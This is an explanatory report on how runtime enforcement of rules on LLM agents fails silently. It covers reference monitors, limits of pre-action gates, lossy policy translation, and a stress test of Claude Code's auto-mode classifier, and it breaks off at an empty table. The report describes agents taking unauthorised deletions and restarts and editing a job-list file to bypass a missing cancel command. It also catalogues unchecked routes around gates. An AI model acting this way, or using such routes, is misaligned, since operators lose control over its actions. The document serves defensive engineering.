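# How runtime constraint enforcement for LLM agents fails, and why the failures go unnoticed

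## What is runtime constraint enforcement, and when is its failure silent?

Runtime constraint enforcement means checking an AI agent's actions as they happen and stopping those that a rule forbids. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Companies use such agents in software engineering, customer service and healthcare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists a misconfigured deployment and an unauthorised payment among the irreversible effects of agents' actions. According to *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), venture-funded platforms now record what agents do inside companies, in some cases across thousands of agents, and intervene when the behaviour looks anomalous.

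### Rules in the prompt and rules in software

The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, and a program outside the model reads the request and runs the tool. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a runtime built around this division, in which the model proposes actions and the host application authorises and executes them.

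A company's purchasing agent might take requests from staff, look up suppliers, and place orders by calling the function create_po in the accounting system with an amount in euros and a supplier number. Company policy requires a manager's approval for any order above 50,000 euros. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses an agent of this kind as the worked example for its framework of runtime checks, whose name stands for state, action space, reward and constraints.

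The company can write the policy into the agent's prompt, the text that instructs the model. That probably makes a forbidden order less likely, but it can't stop one the model has already requested. The model may misread the instruction or lose track of it in a long task. Someone may also plant a contrary instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. The company can instead put a few lines of code between the model and create_po. Whatever the model has read or concluded, this code compares the amount with 50,000 and blocks the order if it lacks a required approval.

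A constraint is a rule stated so that software can act on it, and a predicate is the test that decides whether a given action breaks the rule. In this example, an action breaks the rule if the tool is create_po, the amount is greater than 50,000, and no approval is on record. Even a test this short leaves room for error. Besanson writes the threshold as "at or above" 50,000 euros in the specification but as "above" in the simulation, so the two treat an order for exactly 50,000 differently. The purchasing agent's rule uses "above".

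The software that intercepts actions, evaluates predicates and carries out the verdicts is the enforcement layer, and it can sit in several places. Besanson ranks them:

- The prompt is the weakest, acceptable for low-stakes preferences only.
- Code in the program that runs the agent is better, although an agent may find a route around it.
- A check inside the tool is stronger, because every call to that tool runs into it.
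- A check outside the agent's process altogether, such as a network gateway or an access permission, is the strongest.

This ranking is an engineer's judgment and seems sensible, but the paper's simulation has no prompt-only baseline, so it does not measure how much worse prompt rules perform. Prompt rules are still useful alongside the other methods, because a model whose prompt states the limit wastes fewer calls on orders that the software will refuse.

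Most defences in use test single calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the defences shipped with tool-using agents as mostly rule-based, and names three systems, AgentSpec, Progent and GuardAgent, that evaluate predicates on tool calls. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but noted that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They also gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

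### The reference monitor

The idea of putting a checking component between an untrusted program and the things it can affect is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might write a hostile program. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the user may do. The study set three requirements for the monitor.

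1. The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter it, its verdicts are worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs have become part of the security mechanism, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to test.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two hold, or that the checks come out right in every case.

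Anderson showed how a real system fell short. On a Honeywell computer of the time, a hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the register's check switched off. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it. Anderson also insisted that hiring attackers is no substitute for a mechanism small enough to analyse, because the system's security is still unknown when the attackers fail to get in.

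In an LLM agent, the model replaces the untrusted program, and designers have adopted the old requirements more often than they have met them. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* describes a monitor that runs on every tool call and keeps language models out of the decision. The paper acknowledges that the monitor is only partly tamper-proof and that the component small enough to verify is a text-pattern matcher, which an adversary can evade. Proving the matcher correct would therefore not show that it tests for the right thing.

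*Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor that intercepts every tool call has complete coverage only of the actions the agent declares as tool calls. The agent may also act in other ways. The paper's design instead monitors the input and output of the machine the agent runs on, so coverage no longer depends on the interface the agent uses.

### One order at four enforcement points

Besanson divides the enforcement layer into four parts. Suppose the purchasing agent requests an order for 62,000 euros.

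The **pre-action gate** evaluates predicates before a tool call runs. It reads the tool name and the amount, finds no approval, and stops the call. If the rule were a hard constraint, which allows no exceptions, the call would stay blocked. But the approval rule is an escalation constraint, which requires a person to decide, so the gate passes the order on to someone who can.

The **escalation router** holds the order and sends it to the procurement managers. If a manager approves, the call goes ahead, and if a manager refuses, the agent has to plan again. If the manager changes the amount, the changed order goes back through the gate. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the router treats the order as refused. The example assumes two managers who need six minutes per case on average, so together they can decide at most twenty cases an hour. As the rate of escalations approaches that limit,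 waiting times rise steeply, and the router starts to refuse orders that no manager has looked at. An approval can also be wrong. *Agenra* (2026) describes a system with a formally verified core that checks each call before the tool runs. Its monitor confirms that an approval exists and uses it up, but cannot check whether the reviewer judged correctly.

The **action-time monitor** wraps the tool while it runs and can interrupt it. It suits limits that depend on partial results, such as accumulating cost. Besanson gives no purchasing example, but one might be an accounting system that enters an order line by line, with a monitor that stops the call when the running total passes the 62,000 euros the manager approved.

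The **post-action auditor** runs after the action and before the agent's next step. The purchasing agent has a spending cap of 500,000 euros in any 24 hours, with a warning level at 475,000. If a new order takes the total to 480,000, the auditor slows later orders but cannot recall the one just sent. Besanson therefore insists that a hard constraint the gate can evaluate should never be left to the auditor.

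### What must hold for a constraint to bind

Besanson tested the design in a simulation of 1,000 purchase orders, repeated 50 times, with an agent rewarded for spending as much as possible. About 27 orders per run broke the 50,000-euro rule when the only control was an audit afterwards, and none did with the gate in place. This result depends on the paper's stated assumptions that the predicate is exact, the check is active at every step, and nothing can bypass it. When the predicate missed 10 per cent of forbidden orders and enforcement failed 5 per cent of the time, 3.66 forbidden orders per run went through.

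Simple multiplication gives nearly the same number. The two error rates together let through about 14.5 per cent of 27 orders, or roughly 3.9. The simulation therefore illustrates how the parts combine, not how often real checks miss or fail. Unless the enforcement layer's error is exactly zero, the remaining violations depend on both that error and how many forbidden orders the agent attempts. This puts in doubt the paper's claim that they depend on the error "rather than" on the number of attempts.

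The three assumptions are part of a longer list. The approval rule binds the purchasing agent only if all of the following are true, and each one that breaks causes a different class of failure.

1. **Software can test the rule.** "Above 50,000 euros" passes. "Orders must be reasonable for the department's needs" does not, and a company that has both in its policy may end up enforcing only the one that was easy to code.
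2. **The action reaches the check.** If the agent can also operate a web browser, it can order from a supplier's website, and create_po never runs.
3. **The predicate judges correctly.** The policy may count tax while the predicate reads the net amount. An order for 45,000 euros plus 20 per cent tax costs 54,000 and passes.
4. **The rule is current.** Finance lowers the limit to 25,000 in March, and the gate still has 50,000 in June.
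5. **The rule survives delegation.** The purchasing agent hands the job to a second agent that specialises in sourcing, and nobody has given the second agent a limit.
6. **The check runs, and something carries out its verdict.** The gate may have crashed, or an engineer may have left it in a test mode that records "blocked" and lets the order through.

Some failures fit more than one class. An order placed by a sourcing agent with no gate is both a failure of delegation and an action that never reached a check. The distinction is still useful because the classes need different repairs. Better predicates, for example, won't stop an order that goes through the browser.

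### Errors of judgement and missing verdicts

A check that runs can make two kinds of error: a miss, where it allows a forbidden action such as the 54,000-euro order above, and a false block, where it stops a permitted one. Tightening a predicate usually reduces misses but adds false blocks, and the right balance depends on how much harm each does. In an illustration by Besanson, a false block is a loss of 1 unit and a miss is a loss of 100. Tightening that raises the rate of false blocks from 1 to 5 per cent of actions is then worthwhile if it lowers the rate of misses by more than 0.04 percentage points, not counting the managers' time.

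Sometimes the check gives no verdict because the service that evaluates the predicate is down or no manager is available. A system that then allows the action fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed. Failing closed means that a broken gate stops all purchasing. Besanson still requires it for escalations, arguing that a router which allows orders when no manager is free would let them through unchecked at the busiest times.

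### Silent and loud failure

Suppose the gate has stopped working and the agent requests its 62,000-euro order without approval. In one company the failure is loud, because the accounting system has its own limit and rejects the order with an error. No money moves, and the agent reads the error and can ask for approval. The error also goes into a log, where an engineer may see it and wonder why the order got that far.

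In another company, the accounting system accepts any well-formed order because its designers wrote it for employees who knew the policy. When the agent places an order that breaks the policy, the system returns an order number, just as it would for a permitted order. The agent carries on, and the dashboard counts one more completed purchase. An enforcement failure is silent when, as here, it produces no error or alert that anyone could act on. Such failures can also harm the agent's own task. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small predicates placed before the tools raised the task success rate by blocking actions that would have corrupted the stored data without notice.

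Whether a failure is silent depends on who could have noticed it. At least two parties could, the agent and the people who operate it, and a signal may reach only one of them. If an error message goes only to the model, the operators don't see it. If the enforcement layer withholds an order without telling the agent, the agent continues as though the goods were on their way. To prevent this, the design in *Kairos* has the monitor report every refusal to the agent. The gate's failure is still silent if the violation is discovered by other means, such as an accountant finding the unapproved order at the end of the quarter.

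Misses are much more likely than false blocks to stay silent. An employee whose order is wrongly blocked is waiting for a delivery and will complain. If the gate wrongly allows an order, the employee gets the goods and the supplier gets paid, so neither has a reason to report it to the security team. An operator who adjusts the rules in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them.

Good records do not reveal every failure either. Besanson supplies a program that compares the trace, the recorded sequence of actions, checks and verdicts, with the specification. For each recorded action, it tests whether the applicable constraints were evaluated at a permitted point, whether the response was the declared one, and whether someone with authority was responsible for the action. It found no discrepancy in any of the 50 simulated runs. Such a program can catch a check that the trace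 shows was skipped, but it examines only recorded actions, so it misses an order placed through the browser, which left no record. It also passes the 54,000-euro order, because the trace shows an evaluated predicate and a permitted amount, and every order checked against last year's limit. To cover the browser case, Besanson separately requires someone to inspect the system's structure for paths around the checks. Besanson leaves the organisation that deploys the agent to keep the predicates correct and up to date.

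## Which rules cannot be checked while the agent runs?

A gate must allow or block an action before it runs, using only what has happened so far. Some rules can't be checked at that point, however precisely they are worded. But in the policies that researchers have examined, most of the rules that a gate can't enforce are about what the agent tells people or how it uses its judgement, neither of which appears in a tool call.

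### Stopping an action before it happens

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when its next step would break the policy. It proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, because they have no information about the future or about other runs the program might have made. A safety property is a rule that some "bad thing" never happens. Every run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step, and nothing the program does afterwards can make the run acceptable.

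One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt the program at the next attempt to send. The purchasing agent's 50,000-euro rule can be enforced the same way, because the breach occurs when an unapproved order goes out. Rules that depend on past actions can be enforced at run time, as Basin et al. (2012) note of access rules based on history. A gate could enforce the 24-hour spending cap by adding each new order to the running total and blocking the order if the total would exceed the cap.

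The rule that a customer who has paid must receive the service is different, because there is no step at which the monitor should intervene. If the customer paid an hour ago and the seller has done nothing, the rule isn't broken yet, since the seller may still deliver. Halting the seller would guarantee that the service never comes. Similarly, a purchasing policy might require the agent to tell employees when it can't place their orders. If the agent moves on to other work without telling them, none of its tool calls breaks the policy.

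Adding a deadline such as "within one hour" turns the rule into a safety property, because the breach now has a definite moment. But a monitor can't stop the clock, as Schneider points out, and the hour runs out whether or not the program is still running. The post-action auditor could report the late message, but the gate could not have prevented it. So this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

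A monitor cannot check rules about what somebody can infer. Whether a supplier can work out the company's budget from the agent's messages depends on what the agent would have written if the budget had been different, but a monitor can check only the messages the agent actually sends. The company can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the agent to write to suppliers after reading the budget, but this also blocks harmless messages. Schneider notes the extreme case, a rule that permits nothing.

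### Delaying an action, or adding one

The limit depends partly on the assumption that a monitor can only halt the program. In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one the program did not request. These monitors, which they modelled as edit automata, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, a monitor can enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. It withholds each payment until the program produces the confirmation, then releases both. If the confirmation never comes, the payment never goes out, so the rule still holds.

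This works only if the program can continue while its payment is on hold. An LLM agent often can't, because it needs the result of one call to choose the next. For example, if the accounting system issues an order number only once the order exists, the agent can't send a confirmation quoting that number while the monitor is holding the order. Besanson's escalation router also holds orders, but only until a manager decides, and that decision doesn't require any further action from the agent.

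A monitor cannot insert every action. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) mentions actions that require a secret key the monitor does not have. Similarly, a purchasing gate cannot place an order itself if the order needs a manager's digital signature.

### What a gate can guarantee for an agent

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents whose tools have irreversible effects. In Ray's model, a gate can allow, block or replace each action the agent proposes. The actions that go through must never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. The gate must also leave the agent's proposals unchanged if they all comply with the policy. Without this second condition, a gate that blocked everything would pass.

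Ray proves that a gate can meet both conditions exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's records are enough to determine whether the actions so far are acceptable. Those records may include a fixed number of stored values and a running count for each recipient or account. The gate updates them after every action and refuses any action that would lead to a forbidden state. The payment rule fails this test because the confirmation comes after the payment. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed. A gate that must decide at once can therefore enforce only some of the policies that an edit automaton can.

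The paper's example is an assistant that handles email and payments. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient is enforceable, and so is a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. A third rule forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. Checking the list is easy, but checking for personal data requires interpreting the message. Ray's theorem assumes that correct answers to such questions are available. A real deployment would have to get them from a classifier or another language model, and its guarantee would be no more reliable than those answers.

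The theorem also assumes that blocking an action has no consequences of its own, such as a retry. Enforcing the daily cap requires a trusted clock. The theorem is a mathematical result, and the paper's experiments do not test it.

Another proof concerns rule languages with two counters that can go up or down, where rules can test whether either counter is at zero. No program can decide, for every set of rules in such a language, whether the rules ever forbid anything. A company could therefore have a rule that never fires and no general tool for finding it. Ray identifies a more restricted language in which this question can always be answered. Its counters only go up, and rules can compare them only with fixed numbers. The restricted language can still express spending caps, quotas and revocation.

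### Rules about the order of actions

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a practical system for rules about sequences. It keeps a trace of each tool call's inputs and outputs, along with relevant facts from the tools' own data. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C checks whether the trace would still satisfy the rules with that call added. If not, Agent-C makes the model generate a different call.

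One retail policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity, by email address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. In Agent-C's language the rule takes the form "before get_order_details, there must have been a call to find_user_id_by_email", with three conditions attached:

- The earlier call must have found a user.
- That user must own the order.
- The order must exist.

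In one test, an agent disclosed an order to a customer it had not identified, even though a language model was judging its output against the policy. When Agent-C was the safeguard instead, it blocked the same call until the agent had looked up the customer.

The rule can use the output of find_user_id_by_email, which has already finished, but not the output of get_order_details, because the check happens before that call runs. Similarly, a rule might forbid the purchasing agent from placing orders that will arrive after the end of June. If the delivery date appears only in the reply to create_po, no gate can apply the rule in time. If there is also a tool for requesting quotations, the company can require a quotation with an acceptable date before create_po may run. This requires an extra call, and the supplier may still change the date between the quotation and the order.

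With Agent-C, policy conformance rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5, and both models completed slightly more tasks. However, Agent-C guarantees conformance only to the formal rules, and those printed in the paper do not quite match the policy sentences they were translated from. The identity rule recognises only the email lookup and protects only one tool, so the full policy would need more clauses. Another policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". For the gift card option, the formula tests only whether the payment method's identifier contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but it does not test whether the card exists. The refund tool may check that itself.

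### What a medical-records policy loses in translation

Many requirements are too vague to turn into a formula. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks and found that 85 per cent contained no verifiable requirement. They then examined three policies in detail, two from existing benchmarks and one they had generated. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 in-scope requirements (74 per cent), and all but five of those needed only simple checks, such as testing the arguments of a call.

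The lowest share, 34 of 57 rules, came from the policy for an assistant that works with electronic medical records. The assistant's benchmark, MedAgentBench, had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues used language models to draft one with 88 rules. They set 31 aside, for example because a rule only gave information or applied to no tool the agent had. The share for a hospital's own policy might be higher or lower.

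Across the three policies, the unenforceable requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it". Hong and colleagues suggest a weaker rule that code can enforce, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A customer who writes "I want my money back" would get no compensation, and the agent could still promise it in the chat.

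In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tried to translate the same medical policy automatically. A language model writes the rules in Cedar, a language for access-control policies. A program then checks them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that could never apply, and another language model judges whether they match the original text. Mondl and colleagues say that Hong and colleagues' earlier study had hand-written checks for 23 of the 88 rules and that their own method covers more, but they don't say how many it covers. The figure of 23 conflicts with the earlier study, which counted 34 enforceable rules and implemented them all. Mondl and colleagues cite that study under a different title, so they may have used an earlier version.

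Their appendix lists 39 prohibitions. Of these, 19 come from the policy's text and cover 17 of its numbered clauses. The other 20 copy checks from the software that Hong and colleagues had written. The appendix also describes the policy as 56 bullet points, so these counts can't be soundly converted into a share of 88 rules.

Mondl and colleagues report that their rules would have blocked 167 of 300 recorded runs in which the earlier checks were active and, by those checks' own measure, left no violations. They present this as evidence of wider coverage, but it is weak evidence because an incorrect rule can also block runs that follow the policy. One of the copied rules rejects any service request whose priority is not "stat" (immediate), although the policy forbids "stat" unless the user asked for it.

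Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules. They cover how the agent presents itself, frames clinical reasoning, describes what it is doing, and refuses misuse. Ten clauses from other sections also have no rules, including bans on helping to re-identify patients, filling in details the user did not give, and claiming without verification that an action succeeded. Cedar can block the agent's tool calls but not the text it writes. No rule in the set would stop the agent from telling a doctor that it has ordered a drug when the order failed, and the patient may then go without treatment.

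Other clauses became rules that omit much of their original meaning. The policy restricts the use of patient data to patient care. The Cedar rule checks whether the "purpose" field of a call reads "patient care", but the agent fills in that field itself. An agent retrieving records to satisfy someone's private curiosity passes the check if it enters "patient care". Similarly, "retrieve only what's needed" became a limit of 50 records per query, so a query for 40 unnecessary records is allowed.

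### Why nobody notices a missing rule

The Cedar rules permit every action by default, and specific rules forbid some of them. When someone drops a rule in translation, the default permits actions that break it, and the log records "default allow", as it does for harmless actions. Nothing triggers an alert, because there is no predicate that could fail or give a wrong answer.

The usual checks on the enforcement layer also miss rules that nobody put in the formal specification. Besanson's audit program can't report them, and a machine-checked proof that the monitor applies its rules correctly would cover only the rules it has. Cedar's analysis tools can find a contradictory rule or one that never applies, but they can't detect a missing rule because they have no access to the original policy.

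Mondl and colleagues recorded which clauses they omitted, and why, in comments inside the policy files, where an engineer can read them. A manager who sees only a dashboard of blocked calls will not learn about the omissions, and a high number of blocks may well make the policy look better enforced than it is.

### "Avoid unreliable suppliers"

Suppose the company's purchasing policy also requires staff to avoid unreliable suppliers. An experienced buyer can follow this without a definition, but a gate on create_po needs a test it can run on a supplier number. The accounting system records delivery dates, so an engineer writes a predicate that blocks an order if the supplier made at least five deliveries in the past year and more than 10 per cent of them were late. Here is how this predicate would treat four invented suppliers.

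| Supplier's past year | Verdict of the gate | What a buyer would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deliveries, 3 late | Block | Avoid |
| 40 deliveries, none late, a quarter of the goods faulty | Allow | Avoid |
| 2 deliveries, both late | Allow | Ask around first |
| 30 deliveries, 4 late, the only maker of an essential part | Block | Order early |

The enforced rule covers only punctuality, and only for suppliers with enough of a record. It omits quality, which the accounting system does not store, and warning signs such as news that a supplier is close to bankruptcy. "Avoid" expressed a preference that a buyer could set aside for good reason, but the gate enforces it as a ban. The predicate also applies only to orders, so the agent can still recommend the supplier of faulty goods to an employee who asks for advice, and the employee can then order by telephone.

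The company can recover some of this by sending the third and fourth cases to a manager, though managers will then have more cases to review. It can also have the procurement department keep a list of banned suppliers. The gate can check that list exactly, but people then have to make the judgement that the rule left open. Either way, the company should record which parts of the original sentence no software enforces. Otherwise the log will show "supplier reliability: passed" for the supplier with 25% faulty goods, and an auditor will have little reason to doubt it.

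## How can an action take place without being checked?

A gate can block only the actions that reach it. The principle that a system must check every access to everything it protects is called complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder gave it that name in 1975, and it underlies Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor.

Checking every action is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program. The developers of a conventional purchasing application can read their own code to find every place where it commits money. An agent chooses its steps as it works. It may have several tools that can make the same purchase, its operators may connect more tools later, and a single command may set off dozens of purchases.

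### Routes around the purchasing gate

The purchasing agent's gate runs whenever the agent calls create_po. In each of the following cases, the agent does what an employee asked, and the action goes unchecked because of where the company put the gate.

The policy covers spending money, but the check is attached to one function, so an agent can make a purchase by another route without being checked. The browser is the obvious one, but the accounting system may contain others. Suppose it also has a function for amending orders, which the engineers didn't think of as a purchasing function. The agent places an order for 8,000 euros, the department asks for more units, and the agent amends the order to 62,000. The gate checked the original order but did not run again for the amendment. Email is another route, because a supplier who knows the company may treat "please send forty more" as an order.

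Companies also add tools after the engineers have finished the gate. Many agents load tools from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this. If the company connects a travel-booking service in May, the agent can commit the company to a 60,000-euro conference, and a rule that names create_po does not apply. If the gate blocks unlisted tools, the booking produces an error, and somebody has to write a rule before the agent can book anything. If the gate allows them by default, as the rules that Mondl and colleagues generated do, the booking goes through without an alert.

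Operators deliberately exempt some actions that look harmless, because checks take time and false blocks are annoying. For example, a company may let an agent edit files in its own working folder without a check. If the accounting system imports a file of orders from that folder every night, the agent can make an unchecked purchase by editing that file.

Users add exemptions of their own. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets them write rules that approve types of shell command in advance. A shell command is a text instruction to the operating system and can start any program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written at least one such rule. Many rules covered a whole programming-language interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic regards as practically the same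 as allowing every command.

A single command can also have many effects. An employee asks the agent to run the month-end script, which writes forty orders directly into the accounting database. Even a gate that reviews shell commands can check only the script's name, which doesn't include the order amounts.

An action can also go ahead while a related one is still waiting for approval. Many agents can request several tool calls in one step, and the software runs them in parallel. For example, an agent might request the 62,000-euro order and, in the same step, an email telling the supplier to start production. The gate holds the order for a manager, but the email has already gone out by the time the manager refuses. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks. Five of them can pause for approval before an action, and in all five a parallel action went ahead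 during the pause. With live models choosing the actions, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It did not happen in more realistic customer-service tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time, though the frameworks still allowed it.

### A stress test of Claude Code's permission gate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, measured what a deliberate exemption lets through. They studied Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier, itself a language model, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides the agent's actions into three groups:

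- Tools that only read or search run without review.
- Edits to files inside the project directory also run without review. Anthropic's reasons are that routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a classifier, and that developers can inspect the edits afterwards through version control, which records changes to the code.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.

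The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, or the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions.

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 prompts asking for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The 32 prompts of each kind varied in how explicit the request was, how many items it might cover and whether the environment was low-impact or high-impact. For example, the most explicit form named the job to cancel, while the vaguest was only "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For every prompt, a fixed rule based on ticket number, owner and environment determined which items the agent was authorised to touch.

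The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each prompt once in an isolated container with imitation command-line tools. It attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another model, Claude Opus, applied the fixed rule to label each action as authorised or unauthorised. A person independently labelled 50 of them and agreed with Claude Opus on 44. Reversing all six disputed labels would have moved the main result by less than 1.5 percentage points.

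Of the 253 actions, 142 were unauthorised. Auto mode blocked 27 of these and allowed 115, a miss rate of 81.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions. The misses were spread very unevenly across the four tasks.

| Task | Actions that change something | Unauthorised | Unauthorised but allowed | File edits among those allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
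| Deleting stored files | 88 | 84 | 78 | 49 |
| Cancelling jobs | 89 | 32 | 17 | 2 |
| Deleting branches | 32 | 22 | 17 | 0 |
| Restarting services | 44 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 253 | 142 | 115 | 51 |

In the paper, 93 of the 253 actions (36.8 per cent) were file edits that fell outside the classifier's scope. Of these edits, 42 were authorised and did no harm. The other 51 were misses, so the exemption caused 44 per cent of the 115 misses, not 36.8 per cent.

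The classifier reviewed the remaining 64 unauthorised actions but allowed them. They made up 70.3 per cent of the 91 unauthorised actions among the 160 it reviewed. It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones, or 31.9 per cent. The exemption for file edits therefore accounts for slightly less than half of the missed unauthorised actions, and the classifier's errors account for the rest. Extending the classifier to file edits would have lowered the overall miss rate only to about 70 per cent, if it had been no more accurate on them than on the other actions.

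Each test environment kept its records, such as a list of running jobs, in files inside the project directory. When the agent could not find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file to delete the job's entry instead. Ji and colleagues do not regard this as evasion, since the agent used the tool it had. According to the logs, no file edit triggered the classifier.

The gate only slightly raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7 per cent with all permission checks bypassed to 32.8 per cent in auto mode. Most of the improvement came from the classifier stopping some unauthorised service restarts. In the high-impact environments, the classifier blocked more actions, both rightly and wrongly. Its miss rate was 74.7 per cent instead of 88.1, but its rate of false blocks was 34.8 per cent instead of 9.2.

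### From the stress test to ordinary use

Ji and colleagues measured the 81.0 per cent miss rate on prompts they wrote so that authorised and forbidden items lay close together, and more than half of the agent's changes were unauthorised. That share is presumably far lower when a developer asks for a bug fix. The actions were probably also harder to judge than usual. Anthropic reports a much lower miss rate, 17 per cent, on 52 real cases of its agent overstepping. Neither figure shows how often forbidden actions get through in daily work, because that also depends on how often agents attempt them.

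The result for file edits depends even more on the test set-up. Deleting an entry from the list of jobs counted as cancelling the job because the list stood in for the cluster. A real cluster keeps its own records, so the same edit might leave the job running. In some real projects, editing a file does change something outside it, such as when software reads a configuration file and adjusts the company's servers to match. Ji and colleagues name this as the kind of setting where the exemption matters. It is unknown how many Claude Code users work in one.

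The study also used one agent model, ran each prompt once, and tested only actions that went beyond the user's request. It did not cover planted instructions or data theft.

Auto mode has changed since Ji and colleagues tested it in April 2026, and many more people now use it. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic has also given the classifier more information, such as the state of the code repository before a command that might discard unsaved work, and added a category of actions it should never approve. A repeat of the stress test could therefore produce a different miss rate on the actions that the classifier reviews.

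The exemption for file edits appears to remain. Anthropic's August announcement mentions no change to it, and *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes auto mode as letting edits inside the project proceed. However, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode does not automatically approve writes to certain protected locations.

### Why an open path is worse than its average

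An overall miss rate combines two quantities. Let *u* be the share of forbidden actions that take an unchecked path, and *m* the miss rate on the forbidden actions that do reach the check. Then

overall miss rate = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*.

In the stress test, *u* was 35.9 per cent (51 out of 142) and *m* was 70.3 per cent, which gives the overall miss rate of 81.0 per cent. (The 35.9 is close to the 36.8 per cent of all actions only by coincidence.) Even with a perfect classifier, which would have reduced *m* to zero, the overall miss rate would have been 35.9 per cent.

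Two companies can stop the same share of forbidden orders on average but miss the rest for different reasons. Suppose each has 100 forbidden orders a year and stops 90 of them. In the first company, every order passes through the gate, which misses one in ten forbidden orders at random. In the second, the gate stops every forbidden order it checks, but ten are placed through a supplier's website and never reach it.

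In the first company, a department that keeps placing forbidden orders soon gets caught, because the chance that five in a row all pass is one in 100,000. In the second company, if a department's supplier sells only through its website, all of the department's forbidden orders pass, however many it places. The department never appears among the blocked orders, so in the log it looks like the most obedient one in the company.

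If the first company adds a second check that also misses one forbidden order in ten, and the two checks err independently, only one forbidden order in a hundred passes both. Adding another check in front of create_po does not help the second company.

The second company's average is also less stable, because it depends on which route the agent takes. If the accounting system goes down for a week and the agent orders through websites instead, the miss rate jumps even though the gate hasn't changed. The missing command in the stress test had a similar effect. Anyone trying to evade the limit would use the open route every time, making the average from ordinary use irrelevant.

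Some errors in real checks are also systematic. A predicate that ignores tax will pass the same 54,000-euro order every time the agent submits it. But the check at least records its verdict and the order amount, which someone can later compare with the policy.

### Effects hidden inside a requested command

A check can also run on a command without being able to determine what the command will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of "make clean", which programmers use to delete files left over from an earlier build. What it deletes depends on instructions in the project's Makefile. In one project it removes only the leftover files, and in another it removes the source code and its history. An approver that receives only the text of the command can't distinguish the two cases.

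Anthropic instructs its classifier to account for some disguises of this kind. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the script's contents. It can do this because the tool calls include what the agent wrote. They don't include the contents of a script that was already in the project, and even if the agent opens the file first, the classifier doesn't receive the output.

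Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs the agent's command before deciding whether to keep its changes. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, cuts off the network and executes the command while recording its requests to the operating system. It then condenses the record, typically from about 60 kilobytes to one, into a report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reads of stored passwords. A language model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

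To test this, Wu and colleagues extended an existing set of 13 projects into 102 dangerous tasks. In each, the user asks for something ordinary, such as running a deployment tool, but the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Every task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the command in the safe version is always a mistake.

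| Who approves the commands | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
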